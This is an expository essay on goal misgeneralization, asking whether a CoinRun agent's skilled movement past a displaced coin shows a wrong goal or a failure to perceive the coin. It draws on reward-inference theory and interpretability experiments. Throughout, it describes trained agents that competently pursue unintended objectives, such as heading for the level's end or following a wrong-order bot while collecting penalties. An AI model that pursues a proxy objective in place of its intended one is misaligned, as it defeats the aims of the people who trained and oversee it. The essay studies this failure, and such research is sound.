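# Competent navigation as evidence of goal misgeneralization

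## What is goal misgeneralization, and why is skilled movement taken as its sign?

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system, under conditions unlike those of its training, acts competently towards something other than what its designers intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers trained an agent, a program that controls the game's character, to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the hazards but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

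The usual explanation for the failure is that the agent kept its skills after the change but had learned the wrong goal, which was to head for the end of the level, where the coin used to be. The main evidence for this explanation is how well the agent moves.

### The game and the finding

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically endless. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some moving. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

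Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. This produces a policy, a function that turns the agent's observations into actions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) later made CoinRun part of Procgen, a collection of sixteen such games. In Procgen, the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and the policy chooses among 15 actions. The image doesn't label the coin, so anything the agent registers about it must come from the pixels.

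Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this version for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they placed it at a random spot the character could reach. Such a change between training and test situations is called a distribution shift. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, though it sometimes bumped into the coin on the way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, averaged the results over ten training runs, and saw the same behaviour, which nobody disputes.

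Both groups attribute the behaviour to a proxy, a feature that coincides with reward in training but not at test. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so the reward could not favour an agent that headed for the coin over one that headed for the end. Separating the two in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and in the replication by Shah and colleagues, scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough.

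### Two ways to fail

An agent can do badly after a distribution shift in two ways. It may get stuck, move at random or walk into the first obstacle, which is a capability failure. Or it may keep functioning but end up in the wrong place, which is goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learns to follow an expert bot that visits them in that order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

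Researchers care whether an agent lacks skill or has the wrong goal because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an incapable agent can cause only accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Before the experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already described a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". In its toy example, an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go reliably to the blue doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects.

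Out of the same collaboration came a short note by Mikulik (2019), *2-D Robustness*, which turned the remark into a scheme. Instead of asking how much of a system's performance survives a shift, Mikulik proposed two separate scales, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. For some systems one might even prefer total confusion in new situations to competence in the service of a wrong objective. Mikulik also conceded that neither scale had an obvious measure. (Paul Christiano had drawn a similar line in 2018, between benign and malign failures.)

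Demonstrations followed two years later, when jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented the CoinRun result on the forum LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, calling it an "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah commented on the post that it was "particularly clear" here that the capabilities were robust but the objective was not. The two 2022 papers then adopted the name "goal misgeneralization", gave formal definitions and added more cases.

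In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote about a special kind of trained network, one that searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The objective is assumed to be a separate part of such a system, so it makes sense to say that the objective went wrong while the rest kept working. The 2022 papers drop this assumption. Their agents are ordinary networks in which no one has located a goal, so researchers have to infer the division between capability and goal from behaviour.

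### The competence criterion

The rule that emerged is that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent still acts skilfully while failing. This rule can be called the competence criterion, and as an argument about causes it has four steps.

1. After the shift, the agent fails to get the reward it was trained to get.
2. While failing, it moves skilfully.
3. So its capabilities are intact.
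4. So its goal is at fault.

Langosco and colleagues come close to numbering the steps in the slides for their conference talk, which have three bullet points: the policy is capable, it is goal-directed, and "Yet it still fails!" This criterion is still standard. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes. They interpreted the results as goal misgeneralization when a mouse scored well in levels like those of its training but, at test, scored badly on reaching the cheese and well on reaching the place where cheese used to be. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) also defines the term by competent performance combined with an unintended goal.

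Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and in CoinRun they are secure. Step 4 works by elimination, since if only the capabilities or the goal can go wrong, and the capabilities have not, the goal must have. The weak point is the inference from "moves skilfully" in step 2 to "capabilities are intact" in step 3. Movement shows some of an agent's capabilities, but the conclusion requires all those relevant to reaching the coin to be intact, including the ability to recognize it.

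Cobbe and colleagues, who made the Procgen benchmark, wrote that doing well in its games depends mainly on "identifying critical assets" in the image and making the right motor responses. An agent that clears a moving saw has certainly picked out the saw, or at least something that reliably goes with it, but it may not have picked out the coin. It didn't need to in the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, where an agent that goes right and avoids obstacles collects the full 10 points on every level it survives, whether or not its network can tell a coin from the background. Skilled movement is therefore good evidence that the agent perceives the things movement depends on, which never included the coin.

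The way Langosco and colleagues sorted their results does not account for this possibility. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end. An agent with perfect reflexes that could not see coins would never get stuck and would seldom die, so nearly all its failures would be counted as goal misgeneralization.

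The textbook cases of capability failure do not help much here either, because they disturb the agent's vision. Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose images they had altered by changing the contrast. Both manipulations spoil the whole image, including platforms and hazards, so movement breaks down along with everything else. These cases show that a general failure of perception is easy to spot, but a failure to perceive only one object that the agent does not need for navigation would leave its movement as good as before.

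### Detecting, identifying, locating, pursuing

The paper that made CoinRun the standard example of goal misgeneralization leaves doubt about whether the agent fails to recognize the coin or ignores it. Langosco and colleagues introduce the idea by writing that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", and might instead navigate competently to the wrong position. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Later they write that the same agent "generally ignores the coin". In ordinary speech these are different events, since a driver who fails to recognize a friend at the roadside has not ignored the friend.

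A single sentence in an introduction is limited evidence, and this one may mean only that the agent did not recognize the coin as the thing to pursue, which is close to saying that it had the wrong goal. The paper also defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour, requiring that the agent act capably and *appear* to optimize a different reward. An agent blind to coins could meet that definition as well as one indifferent to them. Used this way, the label describes what the agent did but leaves the cause open, while step 4 of the argument is about the cause.

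Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen benchmark, commented on the post by jbkjr and Langosco. Hilton had no doubt that the agent is "best described as trying to get to the end of the level", but suggested two reasons why a coin in an unusual place might count for less in the network's estimate of future reward. The activity that signals a coin might be weaker there, or the later stages of the network might give that activity less weight. Hilton guessed that it was a mixture of both.

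Splitting "going for the coin" into four parts helps keep these possibilities apart. Detecting an object means that something in the agent's processing responds to its presence. Identifying it means that the response also distinguishes a coin from a crate or a patch of decorated wall. Locating it means placing it correctly relative to the character, say two jumps ahead and one platform up. Pursuing it means that all this information steers the agent's movements towards the object.

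An agent can detect a coin without recognizing it, locating it correctly or acting on it. It may process the coin's yellow patch as scenery. It may recognize the coin but rely so heavily on the training layout that it places the coin at the far wall. Or it may recognize and locate the coin correctly but run past it, because nothing in its training tied its actions to coins rather than to the end of the level.

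There are two rival explanations for why the agent ran past the coin. The perceptual explanation is that it failed to register the goal object (the thing it was rewarded for reaching, here the coin), mistook it for something else, or misjudged its location. The goal explanation is that it registered the coin correctly but did not pursue it. Hubinger's red-door example shows how similar these explanations can be. An agent that heads for red objects in a maze with blue doors may have redness as its goal, or it may have doors as its goal and use redness to recognize them.

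The architecture of these agents gives some support to the goal explanation, even before anyone looks inside the trained network. Their convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position in an image, so if the early layers respond to a coin beside the wall, they should respond in much the same way to a coin in mid-level. This makes a complete failure to detect the coin less likely, provided the network learned to respond to coins at all. It gives little reason to think the agent can still identify or locate the coin, since both may depend on the surroundings, which the experimenters changed.

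Watching the agent play does not show whether it has learned the wrong goal or cannot recognize a displaced coin, because in either case it clears the obstacles, passes the coin and reaches the end. Putting the coin in odd places in a few training levels improves the agent's behavior, but this does not distinguish the two explanations either. Langosco and colleagues interpret the improvement as the agent learning to pursue coins. But those levels give it just as much reason to learn to recognize a coin wherever it lies, and it must do both to collect displaced coins reliably.

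## What does competent movement rule out?

What competent movement rules out depends on how we define capability, and the two papers that established the term "goal misgeneralization" define it differently. Langosco and colleagues examine whether the agent's path looks directed toward something. Shah and colleagues ask what the agent could do after a little more training. An agent that cannot recognize a displaced coin will still look purposeful, but it may lack an ability it needs to reach the coin.

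### Scoring a path for purpose

The method for judging paths comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A mechanical description of a network that plays Go is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is far shorter. In their terms, a "device" is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one described by what it optimizes.

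To compare the descriptions, an observer records a trajectory τ (the sequence of situations and actions) and calculates how probable each description makes it. The observer knows neither the agent's reward function R nor the device's rule d, and so averages over all the candidates, weighting each by a prior probability η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

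Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two distributions over trajectories, the agent mixture p_agt and the device mixture p_dev. Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) for the trajectories τ it produces in the test environment. An observer can then infer which reward R the policy seems to pursue, because the probability of R given a trajectory τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

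For a device, p_dev(τ | d) is the chance that the rule d produces the path. For an agent, the observer also has to assume something about how well it pursues its reward. Langosco and colleagues, who use a gridworld (a simple world of squares), assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and a different one otherwise, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This gives direct paths a relatively high probability. Suppose a path has 20 steps, each the only best move towards a certain square. Given that goal, the path's averaged probability is 1/21. With 400 equally likely goals, the agent mixture gives the path a probability of at least 1 in 8,400. Choosing 20 moves at random among four directions would give it a probability of about 1 in a trillion.

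Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote rules to generate four kinds of path, rather than training a policy, and computed both mixtures for each.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
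| Random steps away from a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it lies | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The entries are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better prediction. For the path to the old goal position, the gap between the two columns is 15.9, which makes the path about 8 million (e^15.9) times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. With equal priors, "agent" is therefore almost certain. The reward is low because the goal has moved, so the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1.

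The capability failure starts at a random square and wanders for 50 steps, unless it crosses the one route it has memorized, which it then follows to the goal. The device mixture scores better by about 3, which corresponds to odds of roughly 14 to 1 after allowing for rounding in the table. But guessing 50 moves at random among four directions would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so neither mixture has found much of a pattern. Orseau and colleagues had seen the same with a random walk of 100 steps, which scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, where pure guessing scores 138.6.

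The definition therefore separates purposeful paths from aimless ones, but it does not treat every tidy path as purposeful. Orseau and colleagues tested a system that followed the walls, turning whenever it met one. It scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent, where a lower score means a better fit. Skilled play in CoinRun might also fit the device description better, because "go right, and jump when something is in the way" may describe a good deal of it. Langosco and colleagues did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

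### What the gridworld leaves out

The gridworld doesn't model perception. The state gives the exact row and column of both the agent and the goal, so the goal can't be blurred, hidden or mistaken for part of the wall. The candidates in the agent mixture all act on correct positions and differ only in their reward, so none of them aims for the true goal but has its position wrong.

Suppose a policy seeks the true goal but always misreads the goal's position as the one from training. It would take the shortest route to the old position, which is the path in the table's second row. The calculation would return the same 14.1 and 30, and would favour "reach the old square" as the reward. It cannot identify a perceptual error because none of its hypotheses includes one. The experimenters' rule doesn't settle the matter either, because it sends the path to the old square without specifying whether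 the traveller noticed that the goal had moved.

The general framework is broader than this application of it. Orseau and colleagues allow the agent's model of its environment to be imperfect and to improve with experience, so an observer could average over world models as well as rewards and include the mistaken goal-seeker among the candidates. The observer would then need a prior for each kind of mistake. If two candidates produced the same path, their relative probabilities would depend only on their priors.

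Later definitions have not filled the gap. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines goal misgeneralization using a substitute reward R′. The policy behaves like an R′-maximizer in both training and testing, but this looks like maximizing the intended reward R only in training. An agent that cannot see the coin and runs to the right-hand end of the level satisfies this definition, with reaching that end as R′. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main theory that the policy observes the level it is in, and treat partial observation separately.

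Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, come closer, because they give the agent a subjective model of the world that can differ from the true one. They also assume that the agent "is not mistaken about what it observes". This rules out a mistake about the coin's position if the agent observes that position directly, but an agent that observes pixels can be right about every pixel and still wrong about the coin. Either way, their definition of goal misgeneralization does not include the subjective model. It requires the agent to behave optimally for the training objective in training, and then, on new distributions, optimally for some other objective and very badly for the original one. An agent that is excellent at reaching the end of the level could therefore qualify regardless of what it takes the coin to be.

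### Capability as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues define capability by what a model could easily learn to do. A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to perform the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt or training the model on a small amount of extra data. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it amounts to performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, in the test setting:

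- the model's capabilities include those necessary to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They offer this account of capability as provisional. They choose their examples using three further requirements, labelled P1 to P3. Under P1 (misgeneralization), the model must behave well in training and badly at test, before any tuning. Under P2 (robust capabilities), it must have clear capabilities that it "visibly retains" at test. Under P3 (attributable goal), there must be some non-trivial task on which it scores nearly as well as possible.

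As Shah and colleagues point out, the definition requires the model to be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the test setting, which Langosco and colleagues do not require. If the model is not capable of this, Shah and colleagues would call the failure one of capability. P2 is weaker than the definition because it requires only visible capabilities, which need not be the ones the intended goal requires. For their sphere-visiting agent, Shah and colleagues list traversing the environment and imitating another agent, but not telling a right sphere from a wrong one. Similarly, a CoinRun agent can satisfy P2 by running and jumping, while the definition also requires whatever it takes to find a coin.

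A toy example in Shah and colleagues' appendix shows that a missing perception would count as a missing capability. An assistant books flights by weighting three features: cost, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. They treat changing the weights as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight even if it never does. It is not capable of choosing the option with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features carries that information. By analogy, a CoinRun network with a feature that responds to coins is capable of pursuing them even if that feature does not steer movement, while a network with no such feature lacks the capability.

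The two definitions can therefore disagree about an agent that cannot recognize the displaced coin. By Definition 2.1, the agent has misgeneralized its goal, because its reward is low and its path is purposeful. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether recognizing the coin is a necessary capability and whether brief tuning would restore it. Recognition is fairly clearly necessary, since an agent without it could reach the coin reliably only by searching the whole level. Whether the tuning is brief enough is harder to judge, because the definition sets no limit. If the agent learned to recognize displaced coins from a hundred levels, and learning from scratch took a million, it would count as having had the capability all along, even if its network did not distinguish the coin from the background when the agent ran past it.

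Definition 2.1 thus classes both shallow and deep failures of recognition as goal misgeneralization, while the other definition includes only sufficiently shallow ones. Whether either kind should be called goal misgeneralization is a separate question from what the skilled movement is evidence of.

### What skill counts against, and what it leaves open

Skilled movement is strong evidence against any fault that would have impaired the movement. These faults include global failures of vision, such as the flipped view in Shah and colleagues' test or the altered contrast in Langosco and colleagues' slides.

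Competent movement also counts against random action, which rarely carries a character across a level full of hazards, and against memorization. An agent that replays the button presses that worked in one layout should soon fail in another. Langosco and colleagues treat varied training as a precondition of goal misgeneralization because without it, agents tend to memorize simple action sequences that fail after a shift.

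That leaves the faults confined to the coin. Detecting, identifying, locating and pursuing it can each fail, and pursuit can fail in two ways, so at least five explanations remain:

- the network does not detect the coin;
- it misidentifies the coin;
- it locates the coin wrongly;
- it registers the coin correctly and has some tendency to move towards it, but a stronger tendency to go right overrides this;
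- it registers the coin correctly, but the coin has no pull on the agent's movements at all.

The perceptual explanation covers cases where the agent doesn't detect the coin, misidentifies it or gets its location wrong. The goal explanation covers cases where the agent perceives the coin correctly but either has no tendency to pursue it or has one that a stronger tendency overrides. An agent with an overridden tendency to pursue coins has learned part of the intended goal, and a small change in the strength of its tendencies might be enough to correct it.

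Agents that otherwise function do make mistakes of this selective kind. In another of the games that Langosco and colleagues modified, the agent earns reward by opening chests with keys, and the top right corner of the screen shows the keys it has already collected. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the displayed keys, apparently mistaking them for more keys in the maze. In most episodes, it gathered keys and opened chests without trouble.

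### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much we can infer from competent movement. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a CoinRun agent has failed to collect displaced coins, and a researcher, before watching it play, assigns probabilities of 0.50 to a global breakdown, 0.20 to the perceptual explanation and 0.30 to the goal explanation. The researcher then watches the agent clear every obstacle, pass the coin and reach the end. An agent with a global breakdown would do this perhaps 1 time in 100, while an agent that doesn't recognize the coin, or recognizes it but doesn't pursue it, would do it perhaps 90 times in 100.

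| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this run | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global breakdown | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Perceptual explanation | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.40 |
| Goal explanation | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.59 |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.455. The probability of global breakdown has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01. The goal and perceptual explanations have both nearly doubled in probability, and the ratio of perceptual to goal is still 2 to 3. Competence feels like evidence for the goal explanation because the probability of that explanation has risen from 0.30 to 0.59. Ten more runs of the same kind would drive the probability of a breakdown towards zero and leave the ratio unchanged.

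A researcher who had never considered the perceptual explanation might start with probabilities of 0.50 for a breakdown and 0.50 for a wrong goal. The same run would then raise the probability of a wrong goal to 0.99 instead. The competence criterion, if read as an argument about causes, leaves out the perceptual explanation in the same way.

The perceptual and goal explanations tie only if they make the run equally probable, and they may not do so exactly. An agent that mistook coins for hazards might jump over them where there was nothing else to avoid, and one that saw coins and was weakly drawn to them might hesitate as it passed. If the perceptual explanation gave the run a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.90, the ratio would fall only from 0.67 to 0.59. To shift it substantially, a researcher needs an observation that one explanation predicts and the other does not, and both predict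 that the agent will clear the obstacles.

Armstrong and colleagues compared a trained CoinRun agent with a baseline that ignores the image and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. With coins in random positions, the baseline collected 55.50% of them and the trained agent 59.13%. They think the trained agent's small lead plausibly came from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. Collecting a coin is therefore weak evidence that the agent saw it, and missing a coin is weak evidence that the agent saw it and ran past.

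### Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

The tie is a special case of a more general result. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a system's reward from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split whatever produces the behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains everything about how well the system pursues its reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the reasons people pursue theirs badly.

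Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives meets this condition. Even an observer who knows what the system would do in every situation therefore cannot tell which reward lies behind its behavior, so watching for longer does not help.

Preferring simple explanations does not make the inference valid. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest ways to split any policy into a reward and a planner are ones nobody would accept. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does, and the planner greedily maximizes it. If the sign of the reward is flipped and the planner minimizes reward instead of maximizing it, the policy stays the same and the description is barely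 longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.

In CoinRun, the reward "reach the coin" combined with a planner that misjudges where the coin is can yield the same policy as the reward "reach the end" combined with a planner that perceives everything correctly. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about the planner. Inferring a wrong goal from skilled movement assumes that the planner perceives the coin correctly.

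There is still some hope of answering the question. Most of the splits that the theorem allows are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some minimal assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), methods that infer rewards from behaviour must either assume how rewards produce behaviour or learn it from examples. The theorem also covers only behaviour, and researchers who have trained a network can look at its internal activity as well. People who study records of human choices usually cannot do this for their subjects.

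Economists face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from sequences of choices, because several reward functions can rationalize the same behaviour. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) names this as a problem common to econometrics and machine learning. The econometric models it describes assume that the analyst sees only part of what the decision-maker sees. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when analysts overlook this, for instance in healthcare. If the record omits something the clinician knew, a good decision looks poor and the inferred reward may mislead. To address this, the paper proposes finding the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

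With the CoinRun agent, the mismatch may be reversed, since the researcher sees a coin that the agent may not register. We can again ask for the smallest change to the scene that would make running to the end the right choice for an agent seeking coins. Moving one coin to the far wall would be enough. A small perceptual error could therefore explain the observed behaviour, though this does not show that the explanation is true.

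### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Some researchers avoid the assumption of correct perception by inferring what a system believes along with what it wants. In the model used in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), an observer watches a series of actions and assigns probabilities to combinations of a goal g and a history of beliefs b. The formula includes these factors:

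P(g) · P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g) · P(b_t | s_t)

P(g) is the prior probability of the goal. P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g) is the probability of each action given the preceding belief and the goal. P(b_t | s_t), the perceptual factor, is the probability of the belief given the actual state of the world, s. For an agent that misjudges where coins are, P(b_t | s_t) is high for beliefs that put the coin at the wall, even when the coin is in the middle of the level. In the paper's application, however, the agent has perfect knowledge of its environment, so beliefs equal states, the perceptual factor disappears, and a wrong belief can't cause a wrong turn. Langosco and colleagues make the same simplification in their gridworld.

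In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed people the route of an agent choosing where to eat and asked them to explain it, without telling them whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. Some people thought the agent preferred one donut store over another. Others thought it did not know a store was open, or falsely believed that a noodle shop was open. The paper's model could represent both kinds of explanation because it treated preferences and beliefs as separate unknowns.

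Joint inference keeps the perceptual explanation in the calculation, but it cannot separate explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a network called ToMnet learned to predict the behaviour of simpler artificial agents by observing them. Some of these agents were blind, and others saw only a small area around themselves. ToMnet could readily distinguish the blind agents and those with a three-by-three view, but past behaviour did little to separate a seven-by-seven view from a nine-by-nine one, since mild visual limits mostly did not show in how the agents moved. Because the blind agents could not express a preference between objects through their behaviour, ToMnet's estimate of what they preferred fell back to the prior. The ratio of 2 to 3 in the worked example is unchanged for the same reason.

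Two explanations that fit an agent's past behaviour equally well can still predict different behaviour in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) treat an AI system's model of the world as only partly identifiable, and ask what range of actions the system might take in new conditions given that uncertainty. Two CoinRun agents with identical records could behave differently once someone improved their vision. An agent that had been seeking coins but misjudging where they were would start to collect them, while one that had been seeking the end of the level would keep running towards it.

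### Information in the input

The coin was in the image that the agent received, but a network can receive information without registering it, and it is hard to tell whether it has. The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, is an example.

That agent's input includes the reward it has just received, so a penalty appeared there each time it visited a wrong sphere. The agent did not have to pick an object out of a cluttered image to detect the penalty. Shah and colleagues remark that it is "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realize that it is visiting the wrong places, but it still followed the bot.

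The training gives some reason to doubt that the agent registered the penalties. The partner bot was always right in training, so an agent that followed it had no need to check the reward. The agent also had to remember the order, because the bot sometimes dropped out partway through an episode. Training included an auxiliary loss that taught the network to predict the bot's relative position, but Shah and colleagues describe no comparable loss for the reward input. There is therefore good reason to think that the network tracks the bot, but less reason to think that it tracks penalties while following.

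The agent may have registered the penalties and followed the bot anyway, or the penalties may never have reached the part of its processing that chooses a path. Its skill at getting round obstacles does not show which happened, because it can get round them without using the reward input. The growing total of penalties shows that the signal failed to change the agent's behaviour, but that is true in both cases.

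Competent behavior is evidence that an agent recognizes the goal object when the behavior requires recognizing it. In Monster Gridworld, another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent gains reward by collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after most of the monsters were gone, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on the longer episodes. But they still gathered apples, and the input gives each kind of object a separate channel, so the agents didn't have to recognize objects by their appearance. A failure to recognize apples is therefore an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out a failure to register that the monsters were gone, since monsters were almost always present during the 25 steps of each training episode.

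## Can an agent navigate well without recognizing objects?

Artificial agents can navigate well without recognizing most of the objects around them, and some can do so without sight. But they need information about things that affect their route, such as walls and hazards. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on a CoinRun network, in which researchers weakened one perception at a time and counted the resulting failures.

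### Blinding a CoinRun agent to one hazard

In 2020, researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion time steps and then searched its network for parts that respond to particular objects. They found them mostly in the third of its five convolutional layers. At each position in the image, this layer outputs 32 numbers, one per channel. The researchers calculated how much each number contributed to the network's estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level, then searched these contributions for recurring patterns. Each pattern is a direction v in the 32-dimensional space of channels. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and another to coins.

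To make the agent blind to buzzsaws, the team changed the next layer so that it no longer received anything along the buzzsaw direction. They did this by multiplying that layer's weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. P deletes the part of any activity pattern that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The directions lay close to single channels, so the edit nearly amounted to disconnecting one channel out of 32.

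The team ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. For comparison, they ran the original network in a game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
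| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After the buzzsaw edit, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failures stayed about the same or fell slightly. It still completed 87% of levels. The edit for left-moving enemies was a little less precise, since the agent also failed more often at right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

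The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It caused only about two-fifths as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The team tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond roughly 50% blindness without damaging other abilities. The game with invisible buzzsaws is a cleaner test because it gave the agent no information about them. The agent still completed two-thirds of the levels and avoided enemies as well as ever.

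Both edits removed hazards but left the coin. An agent that cannot see buzzsaws will eventually run into one, but an agent that cannot see a coin beside the far wall might succeed just as often as before. The experimental results make this likely, but no experiment tested it.

The same network also made perceptual mistakes without any editing. Its estimate of success once rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall for a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when it mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Both mistakes were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so nobody could have discovered them by watching it play. In one failed level, however, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it could not take the buzzsaw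 into account while it was hidden, and the agent drifted into the blade.

### Crossing a house without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents with no vision, hearing or touch to navigate virtual copies of real houses. At each step, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal, and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

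The blind agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited. Wijmans and colleagues cite an agent with a depth camera that succeeded in 94.0%. The blind agents took longer routes, however, scoring 62.9% to the sighted agent's 83.0% on a measure that gives full marks only for always taking the shortest path.

The agents navigate by bumping into things and remembering where. They have no collision sensor, but an agent that tries to move forward and hardly changes position has probably hit something. A simple classifier used the network's internal activity to detect, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had ended in a collision. Researchers call such information decodable, meaning that a separate, simple model can read it from the network, whether or not the network uses it. The agents spent most of their time following walls. Without memory they almost never succeeded,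 and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

The agents' memory also contained something like a floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second network to draw the free and blocked areas of a house from an agent's final memory. Its drawings overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for drawings from the memory of an untrained network led along the same route. They then gave one agent's memory to a second agent trained to start with such memories. The second agent made the same trip without the first agent's detours and scored 85.0% for efficiency. This is stronger evidence than the drawings because it shows that an agent can use the stored information to navigate.

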